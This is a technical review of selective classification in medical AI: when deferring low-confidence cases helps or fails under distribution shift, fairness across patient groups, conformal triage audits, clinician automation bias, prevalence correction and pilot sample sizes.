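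A related method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to the training photographs that most resemble those from the new site. It didn't help at first. With a lower learning rate, it worked well on the Indian photographs, but performance on the American ones dropped markedly.

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, training networks on one American collection and testing them on another. For three of five conditions, performance fell as the networks deferred more cases. Both remedies raised the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on diseased and healthy patients) from 75% to about 84%. For the other two conditions, few methods failed badly, and another method did slightly better than either remedy. The X-ray results are harder to interpret because software extracted the labels from written reports, using different methods for the two collections.

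### The gap to a perfect ranking, term by term

Rabanser and Papernot give a general account of why a selective classifier falls short of a perfect ranking. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the classifier is right on case $x$, and let $b(x)$ be the chance that the best possible classifier would be right on it. If $\Delta(c)$ is the difference in accuracy between a perfect ranking and the actual one at coverage $c$, then

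$$\Delta(c) \le \underbrace{E[1-b(x)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E[b(x)-q(x)]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E^*[q(x)] - E[q(x)]}_{\text{ranking}}.$$

$E$ is an average over the accepted cases, and $E^*$ is an average over the same number of cases chosen for their high $q(x)$. (The paper's own formula for the approximation term is zero whenever the classifier answers "class 1", even if that answer is usually wrong. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

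The noise term comes from cases that nobody could classify reliably from the input, such as an ambiguous photograph. The approximation term is the accuracy lost because the classifier isn't the best possible one. The ranking term is the accuracy lost because the confidence score accepts the wrong cases. Rabanser and Papernot also add a term for sampling error in the test set, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and shifts between populations.

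The breakdown is called an "error budget", but its terms don't add up to the gap. The noise and approximation terms alone add up to the selective risk, which is always at least as large as the gap. The breakdown is more useful as a list of possible causes, each with its own remedy. For example, a larger network may reduce the approximation term, and an ensemble may reduce the ranking term.

A small test with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, shows why it helps to separate these causes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the excess AURC was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. But accuracy also rose from 59.6% to 74.5%, and the normalized excess AURC, which adjusts for this, was 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. The larger model answered more questions correctly but was no better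 at ranking its mistakes last. Noise had a large effect. The excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

To study shifts, Rabanser and Papernot sheared, rotated and moved the points in simulated data. They also used the damaged photographs in CIFAR-10-C and the hospital images in Camelyon17. As the damage to the photographs grew, accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ranking at the same coverage. They report a gap on the Camelyon17 images too, but don't give its size. Accuracy can be far below that of a perfect ranking and still improve with every deferral, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a reversal like the one in the retinopathy test.

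The remainder for population shift is also hard to use. Its upper bound is the largest difference between the two sites' averages for any function in a chosen family, which is little help in judging whether a particular score still ranks errors last. A hospital with its own labelled cases would learn more by plotting the risk-coverage curve.

### Why one temperature hardly changes the ranking

Temperature scaling is an obvious repair for overconfidence, but it can't fix a ranking failure. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest raw output for a case, its confidence at temperature $T$ is

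$$\kappa_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{(z_j - z_{\max})/T}}.$$

With two classes the sum has one term, so confidence depends only on the difference between the two outputs. A larger difference means higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling can't change the ranking of cases in the retinopathy test.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one case with raw outputs (−2, −3, −3) and another with (0, −0.1, −3). At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now ranks higher. The first case has two equally weak competing classes and the second has one strong one, and a higher temperature gives more weight to the number of competing classes. Such changes in ranking made little difference in their experiments.

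Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, report the same limitation in a medical test. They trained an ensemble to detect abnormalities in images from inside the digestive tract, all at one resolution, and tested it on 5,909 images at other resolutions. Temperature scaling with data from the new resolutions reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036, but the AUROC stayed at 0.72, compared with 0.99 when the training and test images were a random split of the same collection.

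Yet deferral still worked here. Accuracy rose from 68% at full coverage to 85% when the ensemble answered only its most confident quarter of cases. The retinopathy network had the opposite combination, with a high AUROC over all cases and a confidence score that failed at high deferral rates. A hospital therefore can't tell from the AUROC at full coverage whether deferral will help. (The endoscopy test doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, which may go with different devices or parts of the body. The training pool was also small, at 837 images.)

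### Training a separate error predictor

An alternative to rescaling the confidence score is to train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. The second model can use other information about the case, so it can change how cases rank by confidence as well as rescale their scores.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran an early test of this idea with data from more than one source. Their main model finds the answer to a question in a given passage and was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other collections, such as questions about news stories or trivia. The model was overconfident on questions from the other collections relative to those from SQuAD, so any single threshold accepted too many of the unfamiliar questions.

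The error predictor used seven features: passage length, answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. It learned from 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the five collections, but never the one used in the test. This imitates a developer who has some shifted data but doesn't know which shift to expect. The results below are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the training and test collections from the five.

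| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, main model also trained on shifted data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and shifted data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout passes | 57.5% | 29.6% |
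| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The error predictor trained with shifted data raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 8 points. More than 5 of those points came from using an error predictor, and only 2.4 from the shifted data. Shifted data was more useful for training the error predictor than for training the main model. Averaging 30 dropout passes did slightly better without any shifted data, but takes 30 times as much computation. Even the best of these scores is far from a perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy.

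These coverages also come from curves drawn on the test questions, not from thresholds set in advance.

Later work has extended the idea in two ways. The selector that Fisch and colleagues trained to improve calibration also learns from shifted data, but they simulate the shifts instead of collecting examples. Rabanser and Papernot use an error predictor as a diagnostic test, training a small network on the classifier's internal features to predict its mistakes and comparing these predictions with the classifier's own confidence. If the network predicts mistakes better than the confidence score does, the features contain information about errors that the score leaves out.

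On CIFAR-10, the small network was barely better than the confidence score at predicting errors. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, it predicted the errors of ordinary networks better than their own confidence did, even after temperature scaling. It gained little over ensembles on any of the three datasets. All these tests used training and test images from the same source, so they show where a ranking could improve, but not whether the improvement would hold at another hospital.

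## Whose errors remain among the accepted cases

Coverage and selective risk are averages over all of a site's patients. Both can match their targets while most of the remaining errors fall on patients with one disease or on one group of patients.

### Groups that gain less from deferral

In 2021, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab reported that deferral reliably raises a classifier's average accuracy but can leave its accuracy for some groups unchanged or even lower it. They saw this in five image and text datasets, especially where the classifier had learned a *spurious correlation*, in which a feature usually goes with the right class but is misleading for some groups.

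Their explanation uses the *margin*, which is the classifier's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. (Confidence here starts from zero, where the classifier has no preference between two classes.) A threshold $\tau$ accepts right answers with margins above $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins below $-\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group's cases with a margin below $m$, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

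$$\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)}.$$

Suppose the group's margins are spread symmetrically around a mean $\mu$. The numerator then equals $F(2\mu-\tau)$, and as the threshold rises, the logarithm of the odds changes at the rate

$$h(-\tau) - h(2\mu - \tau), \qquad h(m) = \frac{F'(m)}{F(m)}.$$

For a normal distribution, $h$ falls as $m$ rises, so this rate is positive if $\mu$ is above zero and negative if it is below. The mean is above zero when the classifier is right on more than half of the group. A stricter threshold therefore keeps raising accuracy for groups that the classifier mostly gets right, and keeps lowering it for groups that it mostly gets wrong. (The proof needs $h$ to fall only for margins below the mean, a property called left-log-concavity.)

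In the example below, each group's margins have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy, every case answered | Coverage at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Deferral cuts group A's error rate by almost three quarters and group B's by only a fifth, and it leaves group C worse off. But if 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group C, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, so an operator who looks only at that figure will miss the harm to group C.

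The Stanford researchers also trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before deferral. With those models, deferral improved accuracy in each group.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold defers the smallest subgroups most often. In the liver-scan test, for example, patients with less than 5 mL of tumour made up 2% of the training scans and 31% of the 118 outside scans. When Kutlu and colleagues deferred the 35 outside scans on which the convolutional network was least confident, 66% of the deferred scans had tumours that small, compared with 17% of those kept. The network therefore answered about 14 of the 37 scans with small tumours (38%) and 69 of the other 81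 (85%). Complete failures fell from 29% to 7%, mostly because many of the small tumours were left to the radiologist.

Deferral rates can be similar across groups. In the study of pupils' mathematics answers, Mitton and colleagues deferred 20% of predictions overall and between 16% and 23% in each quarter of pupils ranked by ability, with the lowest rate among the weakest pupils. The rates varied more by school year. Depending on the model, the lowest rate for a year group was 15–18% and the highest was 22–29%, so strict limits on deferral in each year group would require separate thresholds. Similar deferral rates don't show that the accepted predictions are equally accurate for every group.

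### Separate limits for groups and classes

One proposed remedy is to make the score mean the same thing in every group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that under this condition, called *sufficiency*, deferral improves performance in all groups. If the score is also calibrated, a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a right answer in every group. Each group's accuracy among accepted cases then equals the average confidence of those cases, which can't fall as the threshold rises. Coverage can still be much lower in a group whose cases are harder.

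*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes a different rule for small subgroups. When a subgroup has little data, the method uses the broader groups that contain it, and defers only if the evidence rules out every fixed prediction.

A third approach sets a risk limit for each class. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *SCRIB*, give every class $k$ its own threshold $t_k$. For each case, their system lists all the classes whose predicted probability reaches their thresholds. If the list contains one class, that is the answer. If it contains more, the system defers and shows the list to the expert. They choose the thresholds on labelled cases by minimising

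$$\text{share of cases with more than one class} + \sum_k \lambda_k \max(0,\, r_k - r_k^*)^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate among answered cases that truly belong to class $k$, $r_k^*$ is the limit for that class, and $\lambda_k$ is a large penalty.

They tested this on sleep staging, in which a classifier assigns 30-second recordings of brain activity to one of five stages. The N1 stage is hard to recognise and makes up about 5% of the recordings in Sleep-EDF, one of their datasets, so its errors have little effect on the overall error rate. When they used Geifman and El-Yaniv's search to limit the overall error rate to 5%, with no limit for individual stages, the overall rate was 4.5%, but the error rate on N1 was extremely high.

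The next table shows by how many percentage points the error rate of a class exceeded its limit, averaged over the classes.

| Data | Limit | Limit on overall risk only | Class limits, one shared threshold | Class limits, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF | 10% | 16.9 | 16.3 | 0.9 |
| ISRUC (sleep) | 10% | 8.6 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Heart rhythm | 15% | 46.2 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 5.7 | 13.7 | 3.7 |

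If all the 16.9-point excess on Sleep-EDF came from N1, the classifier would have been wrong on more than nine in ten of the N1 recordings it answered.

Class limits reduce coverage because the system can't identify exactly which cases belong to the hard class. Suppose a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 recordings, of which 770 are wake and 30 are N1. It is wrong on 12 of the wake recordings and 20 of the N1 recordings, so its selective risk is 4%, but its error rate on N1 is 67%. To bring that rate below 10%, the operator lowers the threshold for N1, which adds N1 to the list of possible labels for every recording where it is at all plausible. The system then defers 19 of the 20 misread N1 recordings, along with 181 wake recordings. The error rate on N1 falls to 1 in 11, and coverage falls from 80% to 60%.

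Lin and colleagues note that a 10% limit for every class is much stricter than a 10% limit overall. On the heart-rhythm data, the older method deferred more than 90% of recordings even under an overall limit of 15%. Class limits also need enough labelled cases of each class. The X-ray data, where separate thresholds worked least well, included only 34 cases of COVID-19.

### Patients cleared without review

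A limit on label coverage can hide the same imbalance. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines software that predicts whether patients with lung cancer will die within two years. The software outputs a conformal prediction set for each patient. If the set contains only "no event", the software *releases* the patient, so nobody reviews the case. If the set contains only "event", the software flags the case as urgent. If it contains both outcomes or neither, the case goes to ordinary review.

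They trained two models on one public collection of patients and applied them to another, in which 28 of 123 patients (22.8%) had died within two years. The target for label coverage was 90%. Per 1,000 such patients, this allows the sets to miss the true outcome for 100. If all 100 are among the 228 patients who die, the sets contain the true outcome for only 128 of those 228, or 56%. In general, if $\pi$ is the prevalence and $1-\alpha$ is the label coverage over all patients, then

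$$\text{label coverage among event patients} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

At a prevalence of 10% or less, a 90% target guarantees nothing for event patients.

The researchers split the 123 patients at random 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the predictions for the new prevalence, 31 to set the conformal threshold and 61 to test the result. The table gives averages over the splits.

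| Rule | Clinical model: sent to review | Clinical model: event patients released | Imaging model: sent to review | Imaging model: event patients released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% |
| One threshold, after prevalence correction | 43% | 39% | 48% | 41% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 96% | 1.7% | 98% | 1.9% |

For the clinical model, the correction cut the review workload by more than half, but it also caused the software to release 39% of the patients who went on to die (5 or 6 of the 14 in a typical test group). This could not be seen in overall label coverage, which fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Of the patients released, 15% died within two years, compared with 23% of all patients, so a release was weak evidence of low risk.

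The correction could do this because event and non-event patients share a single threshold. Lowering everyone's predicted risk keeps the order of scores within each outcome group but changes how the two groups' scores rank against each other. Non-event patients are the majority, so they largely determine where the threshold falls. The imaging model released about 41% of event patients with or without the correction, so the correction isn't always the cause.

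Another method, which assumes pure prevalence shift, did even worse with the imaging model. It sent only 8% of patients to review and released 85% of those who died.

### Why a class-specific threshold needs nine events

Separate thresholds restore the 90% guarantee for event patients, but only if the calibration sample contains enough of them. The software may leave "event" out of a patient's set only when the patient's predicted risk is below a cut-off. If the sample contains $n$ event patients, the lowest cut-off it can support is the lowest predicted risk among those $n$.

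Now take a new event patient from the same population. If we rank all $n+1$ event patients by predicted risk, the new one is equally likely to be in any position (ignoring ties). The chance that the new patient has the lowest risk, and so loses the "event" label, is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A 90% guarantee requires this chance to be at most 10%, so $n$, the number of event patients, must be at least 9. With eight event patients, the chance is 11.1%, so the software has to include "event" in every set and can't release anyone. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 event patients, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

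Nine events are enough to allow release but not to make it safe at every hospital, because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples. With exactly nine, there is a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) that the cut-off excludes the true outcome for more than a fifth of event patients.

In the audit, a calibration group of 31 patients contained 7.1 events on average, and 77% of such groups had fewer than nine. At this prevalence, a hospital needs 55 labelled patients for a 90% chance of having nine events among them. At a prevalence of 5%, it would need about 260. The hospital also needs patients with events to estimate the correction and test the result.

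This shortage of events, which Li and colleagues blame for the heavy review workload, seems to be only part of the reason. When they increased the calibration group to 61 patients, enough to contain nine events 99% of the time, the clinical model still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of patients who had events. The model probably doesn't separate the two outcomes well enough to release many patients safely.

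These figures come from one retrospective set of 123 patients, and the 200 splits reuse the same 28 deaths. The researchers also excluded patients whose two-year outcome was unknown. The percentages could be very different elsewhere, and the floor of 56% holds only at a prevalence of 22.8%. But the formula for the floor and the nine-event rule follow from arithmetic, so they apply at any hospital that uses these methods with a 90% target.

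### Errors that cluster by diagnosis

Guarantees also weaken when errors cluster. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, studied programs that suggest a diagnosis from a list of a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature. They used a public collection of 10,374 patients with genetic diseases and focused on diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

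Small language models that a hospital could run itself put the right disease first for at most 4.6% of these patients. No threshold can make such a model accurate at 10% coverage, because even if it ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, at most 46% of the answers it kept would be right. A simpler program that compares the findings with published disease profiles was right for 26% of the patients overall, and for about 80% of the tenth on which it was most confident.

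Whether a program was right depended heavily on the disease. Across 207 diagnoses, the correlation between two patients with the same disease was 0.55. If each diagnosis has $m$ patients on average and the correlation is $\rho$, the sample is worth fewer independent patients by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

called the *design effect*. Here it was 2.9, so roughly 940 patients gave only as much information as 322 independent ones.

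Clustering matters more when a new hospital sees different diseases. Suppose a calibration sample has 100 accepted patients, ten with each of ten diseases, and the program is always right on nine of the diseases and always wrong on the tenth. The error rate is 10%, but it depends on which diseases are in the sample. Another hospital with ten other diseases might have two or three on which the program is always wrong.

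Jiang and colleagues tested a method that allows for clustering when it certifies an error rate. When they split patients at random, the true rate exceeded the certified rate in 13% to 23% of splits, depending on the setting. That range was 11% to 44% when the test patients had diseases absent from the calibration sample. The ranges overlap, so new diseases don't always make the certificate less reliable. The researchers estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, more than five times as many as the collection contains.

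The program's confidence also depended on how much the doctor had written down. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings was among the confident cases, but about a quarter of those with more than fifteen were. Yet the program's accuracy was not much lower for patients with one or two findings (19%) than for those with eight to eleven (24%). Patients at a first appointment, or in a clinic that records few details, would therefore be unlikely to get a confident answer.

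### What clinicians do with a deferred case

Selective risk excludes deferred cases, and evaluations often assume that clinicians handle those cases as well as they would without software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Clinicians assessed the first three cases without the software. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the software's predictions either in full or with some withheld. In place of each withheld prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model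 deferred to them.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so this deferral rule was far better than any real confidence score. The results below cover only the conditions for which the rule would withhold the prediction.

| | No software | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
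| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed it, which was no better than when they saw the wrong predictions. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern.

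When the software gave no prediction for a disease, the clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases that had a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the clinicians who had used such software were also older and more often physicians.

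The cases without software always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could explain some of the extra missed treatments. The comparison between the two randomised groups doesn't have this problem, and it shows fewer unnecessary treatments but no fewer missed ones when the software defers. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that an online survey lacks the pressure of a real ward. An earlier experiment on a conservation task found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions, but its participants saw either all of the software's output or none of it.

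If the result holds in practice, a deferred case isn't a safe one. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, the error rate over all patients is

$$\phi R + (1-\phi)\,h,$$

where $h$ is the clinicians' error rate on deferred cases *after the software has told them that it is deferring*. A developer who instead uses their error rate without software could be far too optimistic. In this experiment, for every 100 deferred decisions about a condition that needed treatment, that calculation would predict 31 missed treatments, and the clinicians missed 42.

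The triage audit has the same problem. Its 1.7% includes only event patients whom the software released, and leaves out those whom reviewers will miss after the software sends them to review. To count all missed patients, a hospital has to record what its clinicians decide on deferred cases while the deferral message is on the screen, and count the errors separately for each disease and group.

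## Re-setting the threshold with data from the new site

A hospital that no longer trusts a frozen threshold can set a new one from its own cases. Unlabelled cases take almost no effort to collect, since the software only has to score them, but they provide little information about errors. Labelled cases provide more, but labelling takes expert time, and outcomes such as survival can take years to observe.

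### A new percentile

The percentile rule needs no labels, so a hospital can apply it to its own cases just as the developer did at the source site. With 1,000 cases, the realised coverage will usually be within 3 percentage points of an 80% target. Each hospital needs its own percentile, because coverage pooled across hospitals can meet the target even when it is too high at some and too low at others, as You and colleagues found for label coverage.

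Re-setting the threshold with the new site's scores restores the target coverage but may not restore the selective risk. Clinics B and C had taken over clinic A's threshold of 0.72. If each moves it to its own eighth-highest score (0.61 at B, 0.86 at C), both answer 80% of cases with a selective risk of 12.5%, the same as clinic A. The risk matches because only the scale of the scores differed between the clinics. In the skin-lesion test, the lesions and cameras differed too, and restoring the target coverage on the phone images would have nearly doubled the selective risk.

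A hospital can't tell from the scores why confidence is low. Lowering the threshold is right if a new camera has reduced the scores of ordinary cases, but if the patients are harder cases, a lower threshold accepts those that the old one was meant to stop. And if the most confident predictions are the wrong ones, as with some of the Indian retinal photographs, no choice of percentile will fix the threshold.

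More unlabelled cases don't resolve this. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for prediction sets with a separate threshold for each class. They construct two populations with the same inputs, where one group of inputs belongs to a class in only one of them. The class needs a higher threshold in the second population, but no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two populations. A rule that is safe for both must therefore give needlessly large sets in one of them. The proof allows any kind of shift, so it doesn't rule out methods that assume covariate shift or prevalence shift.

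### Coverage as an alarm

A hospital can also keep the threshold and monitor the share of cases that the software answers. Suppose a clinic normally has 80% coverage and sees 200 patients a week. The weekly number of answers then averages 160 with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the clinic might investigate any week with fewer than 143 answers or more than 177. If coverage drops to 65%, the clinic has about a 97% chance of detecting the change in the first week. If it drops to 75%, the chance is only about one in nine each week. With monthly counts of 800 patients and limits again at three standard deviations, the chance of detecting the smaller drop would be about two in three each month.

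The baseline should be the coverage from the clinic's own first months rather than the target coverage, because a threshold set on 100 held-out cases can easily miss its target by 4 percentage points even when the patients haven't changed.

Counting each type of answer separately makes the alarm more informative. In the earlier screening example, where the disease was rarer at the new site, coverage rose only from 72% to 76.5%, but the share of patients labelled "diseased" fell from 8% to 3.5%. A hospital that tracked only total coverage might have missed the change.

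The alarm can't detect a rise in errors that doesn't change the scores, as in the example with more patients over 65. It also misses changes whose effects on the scores cancel out, such as harder cases photographed with a camera that raises confidence. And it can go off when the accepted answers are no less accurate than before, as it would have for the brain-tumour slides from outside centres. An alarm is therefore a good reason to label some accepted cases, but the absence of one isn't evidence that the error rate has held.

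### Correcting for prevalence

If a hospital is willing to assume a pure prevalence shift, it can correct the probabilities themselves. The Bayes' rule correction given earlier is simpler in terms of odds. When the prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the odds of disease for every patient change by the same factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

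For the earlier change from 20% to 5%, the factor is 0.21, and a stated 0.80 becomes 0.46 as before.

Moving a single threshold on the original confidence cannot reproduce the effect of correction. Suppose the clinic wants a corrected confidence of at least 0.80 for every answer. By the formula, a "diseased" answer then needs an original probability of disease of at least 0.95, while a "healthy" answer needs one of at most 0.54.

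The formula needs the new prevalence, which the hospital may not know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled cases. They had met the problem while classifying the pixels of satellite images by land cover, according to Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*. With two classes, the method works as follows:

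1. Take the source prevalence as a first guess.
2. Correct every new patient's probability to the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

In the screening example, suppose every deferred patient had a stated probability of 37%, which fits the source figures. The guesses are then 20%, 15.2%, 12.2%, 10.3% and 9.0%, and they eventually settle at the true 5%. Averaging the software's stated probabilities would have given 15.2%, about three times the true figure.

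This method relies on probabilities that were calibrated at the source. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, drop that requirement and use only the software's answers. Let $t$ be the share of diseased patients that the software labels "diseased" at the source when it answers every case, and let $f$ be the share of healthy patients that it labels "diseased". If a share $q$ of the new patients get this label, then $q = \pi' t + (1-\pi') f$, so

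$$\pi' = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

In the example, $t$ is 32%, $f$ is 2% and $q$ is 3.5%, which gives 5% again. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as $t$ and $f$ differ. With more classes, the *confusion matrix* (the table of true against predicted classes) must have an inverse. Lipton and colleagues also use these quantities to test whether the class proportions have shifted.

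But a weak classifier makes the estimate noisy, because $t - f$ is small and dividing by it magnifies any error in $q$. With 200 new patients, the estimate of 5% has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 3,750 patients.

The worst danger is a wrong assumption. Suppose the prevalence at the new hospital is 20%, as at the source, but its camera makes more healthy eyes look diseased, so that $f$ is 8% there instead of 2%. The software labels 12.8% of patients "diseased", and the formula, which still uses 2% for $f$, gives a prevalence of 36%. The correction then raises a stated probability of 0.80 to 0.90, when it should have lowered it, because half of the "diseased" answers are now wrong.

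A hospital with some labels can measure the prevalence directly. In their lung-cancer audit, Li and colleagues multiplied every patient's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the average corrected probability matched the share of deaths among 31 labelled patients. At a prevalence of 23%, a share based on 31 patients has a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. Matching the average also doesn't ensure that individual patients' probabilities are accurate. After this correction, the software released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

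### Why the cause matters

Recalibration is easy to misuse because adding a constant to the log-odds can close almost any gap between the average stated risk and the observed frequency, whatever caused the gap. In the earlier lung-cancer example, a stated risk of 30% was too high for patients with sharp scans and too low for those with blurred ones. At the hospital with mostly blurred scans, recalibrating 30% to 38% corrects the average but increases the error for patients with sharp scans from 10 percentage points to 18. If the hospital then replaces its scanner and most scans become sharp, the recalibrated software will be worse than the original.

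The repair should therefore depend on the cause. The odds correction is meant for a change in prevalence, whereas a faulty scanner should be fixed by an engineer. If the two hospitals define the disease differently, they should first agree on a definition, because recalibrating would only fit the software to the difference in definitions.

Finding the cause can take months, though, and the records are sometimes insufficient to identify it. A hospital can measure the error rate on its own patients without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to judge how long that measurement will stay valid.

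### A labelled pilot

In a pilot, the hospital runs the software on its own patients and has experts check the accepted answers. The binomial bound from earlier then gives an upper limit on the selective risk. This assumes that the pilot cases are independent and that later patients come from the same population, but it requires no assumption about how the two sites differ.

If the true selective risk were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 accepted cases would be

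$$0.95^{59} = 4.85\%.$$

If the pilot finds no errors in 59 accepted cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 5%. If it finds one error, it needs 93 accepted cases in total for the same conclusion.

| Errors allowed | Accepted cases needed | Patients needed at 80% coverage | Chance of passing if the true risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 74 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 117 | 44% |
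| 2 | 124 | 155 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 192 | 63% |

The smallest pilot is a poor choice for most hospitals because software with a selective risk of 2%, well under the limit, would fail it 70% of the time. The patient numbers are averages, so a hospital that wants a 90% chance of getting 59 accepted cases would need about 80 patients. Low coverage makes a pilot much longer. The frozen threshold in the skin-lesion test accepted 11.5% of the phone images, so collecting 59 accepted cases would take about 510 images. Only the accepted images need extra labels, since specialists read the deferred ones anyway.

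The hospital has to fix the size of the pilot in advance. Suppose it plans for 59 accepted cases, finds one error, and extends the pilot to 93, hoping to find no more. If the true risk is 5%, the chance of passing at either 59 or 93 cases is 7.5% instead of the intended 5%.

Trying several thresholds on the same pilot causes a similar problem. The usual correction, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's search uses, is to divide the allowed 5% among the tests. With five thresholds, each gets 1%, and an error-free result needs 90 accepted cases instead of 59; with ten thresholds, it needs 104.

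The hospital can test each threshold at the full 5% if it fixes their order in advance, say from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first one that fails. It can then certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the strictest threshold accepts the fewest cases, so it may fail only for lack of data.

### The organ-segmentation audit

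In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) measured how many local cases it takes to replace failed thresholds. Their network outlines 12 organs on CT scans. It gives every voxel (a point in the three-dimensional scan) a score for each organ, and a threshold determines which voxels count as part of the organ. The risk is the average share of an organ's voxels that the outline misses. The software never defers a scan, so this isn't selective risk, but the statistics of certifying a threshold are much the same.

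One study set each organ's threshold on one collection of scans so that, on average, at most 10% of the organ would be missed, and then applied it unchanged to 163 scans from another source. The average share missed exceeded 10% for seven of the 12 organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit, the adrenal glands, had a threshold of zero, which labels the whole scan as adrenal gland and so can't miss anything.

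At a limit of 10% and a confidence of 90%, Adhikary and colleagues needed about 22 to 25 local scans before they could certify any threshold. The lower figure follows from the same arithmetic as the 59 cases above. Since $0.9^{22}$ is just under 10%, 22 scans are barely enough even if all of them are perfect. At 95% confidence the minimum would be 29, and a better network can't reduce either minimum.

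The usefulness of the certified thresholds depended on the statistical bound. A threshold counted as usable if at least half of the voxels it marked belonged to the organ. With 25 scans, a bound that accounts for how much the losses vary certified usable thresholds for six of the 12 organs. An older bound needed 30 to 40 scans for the same six, and with 25 it gave thresholds so low that, for five of them, at most 1% of the marked voxels were correct. Even with the better bound, the pancreas needed about 40 scans, the oesophagus needed about 80, and four organs had no usable threshold with up to 100. Certifying all 12 organs at once, by dividing the allowed error among them, roughly doubled the number of scans required.

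The audit didn't explain why the thresholds had failed. The share missed was nearly the same for patients with and without major surgery, and neither sex nor contrast dye explained much. Adhikary and colleagues couldn't test whether the scanner or protocol was responsible because the scans came without those details. They also describe their sample sizes as optimistic because all the new scans came from one site.

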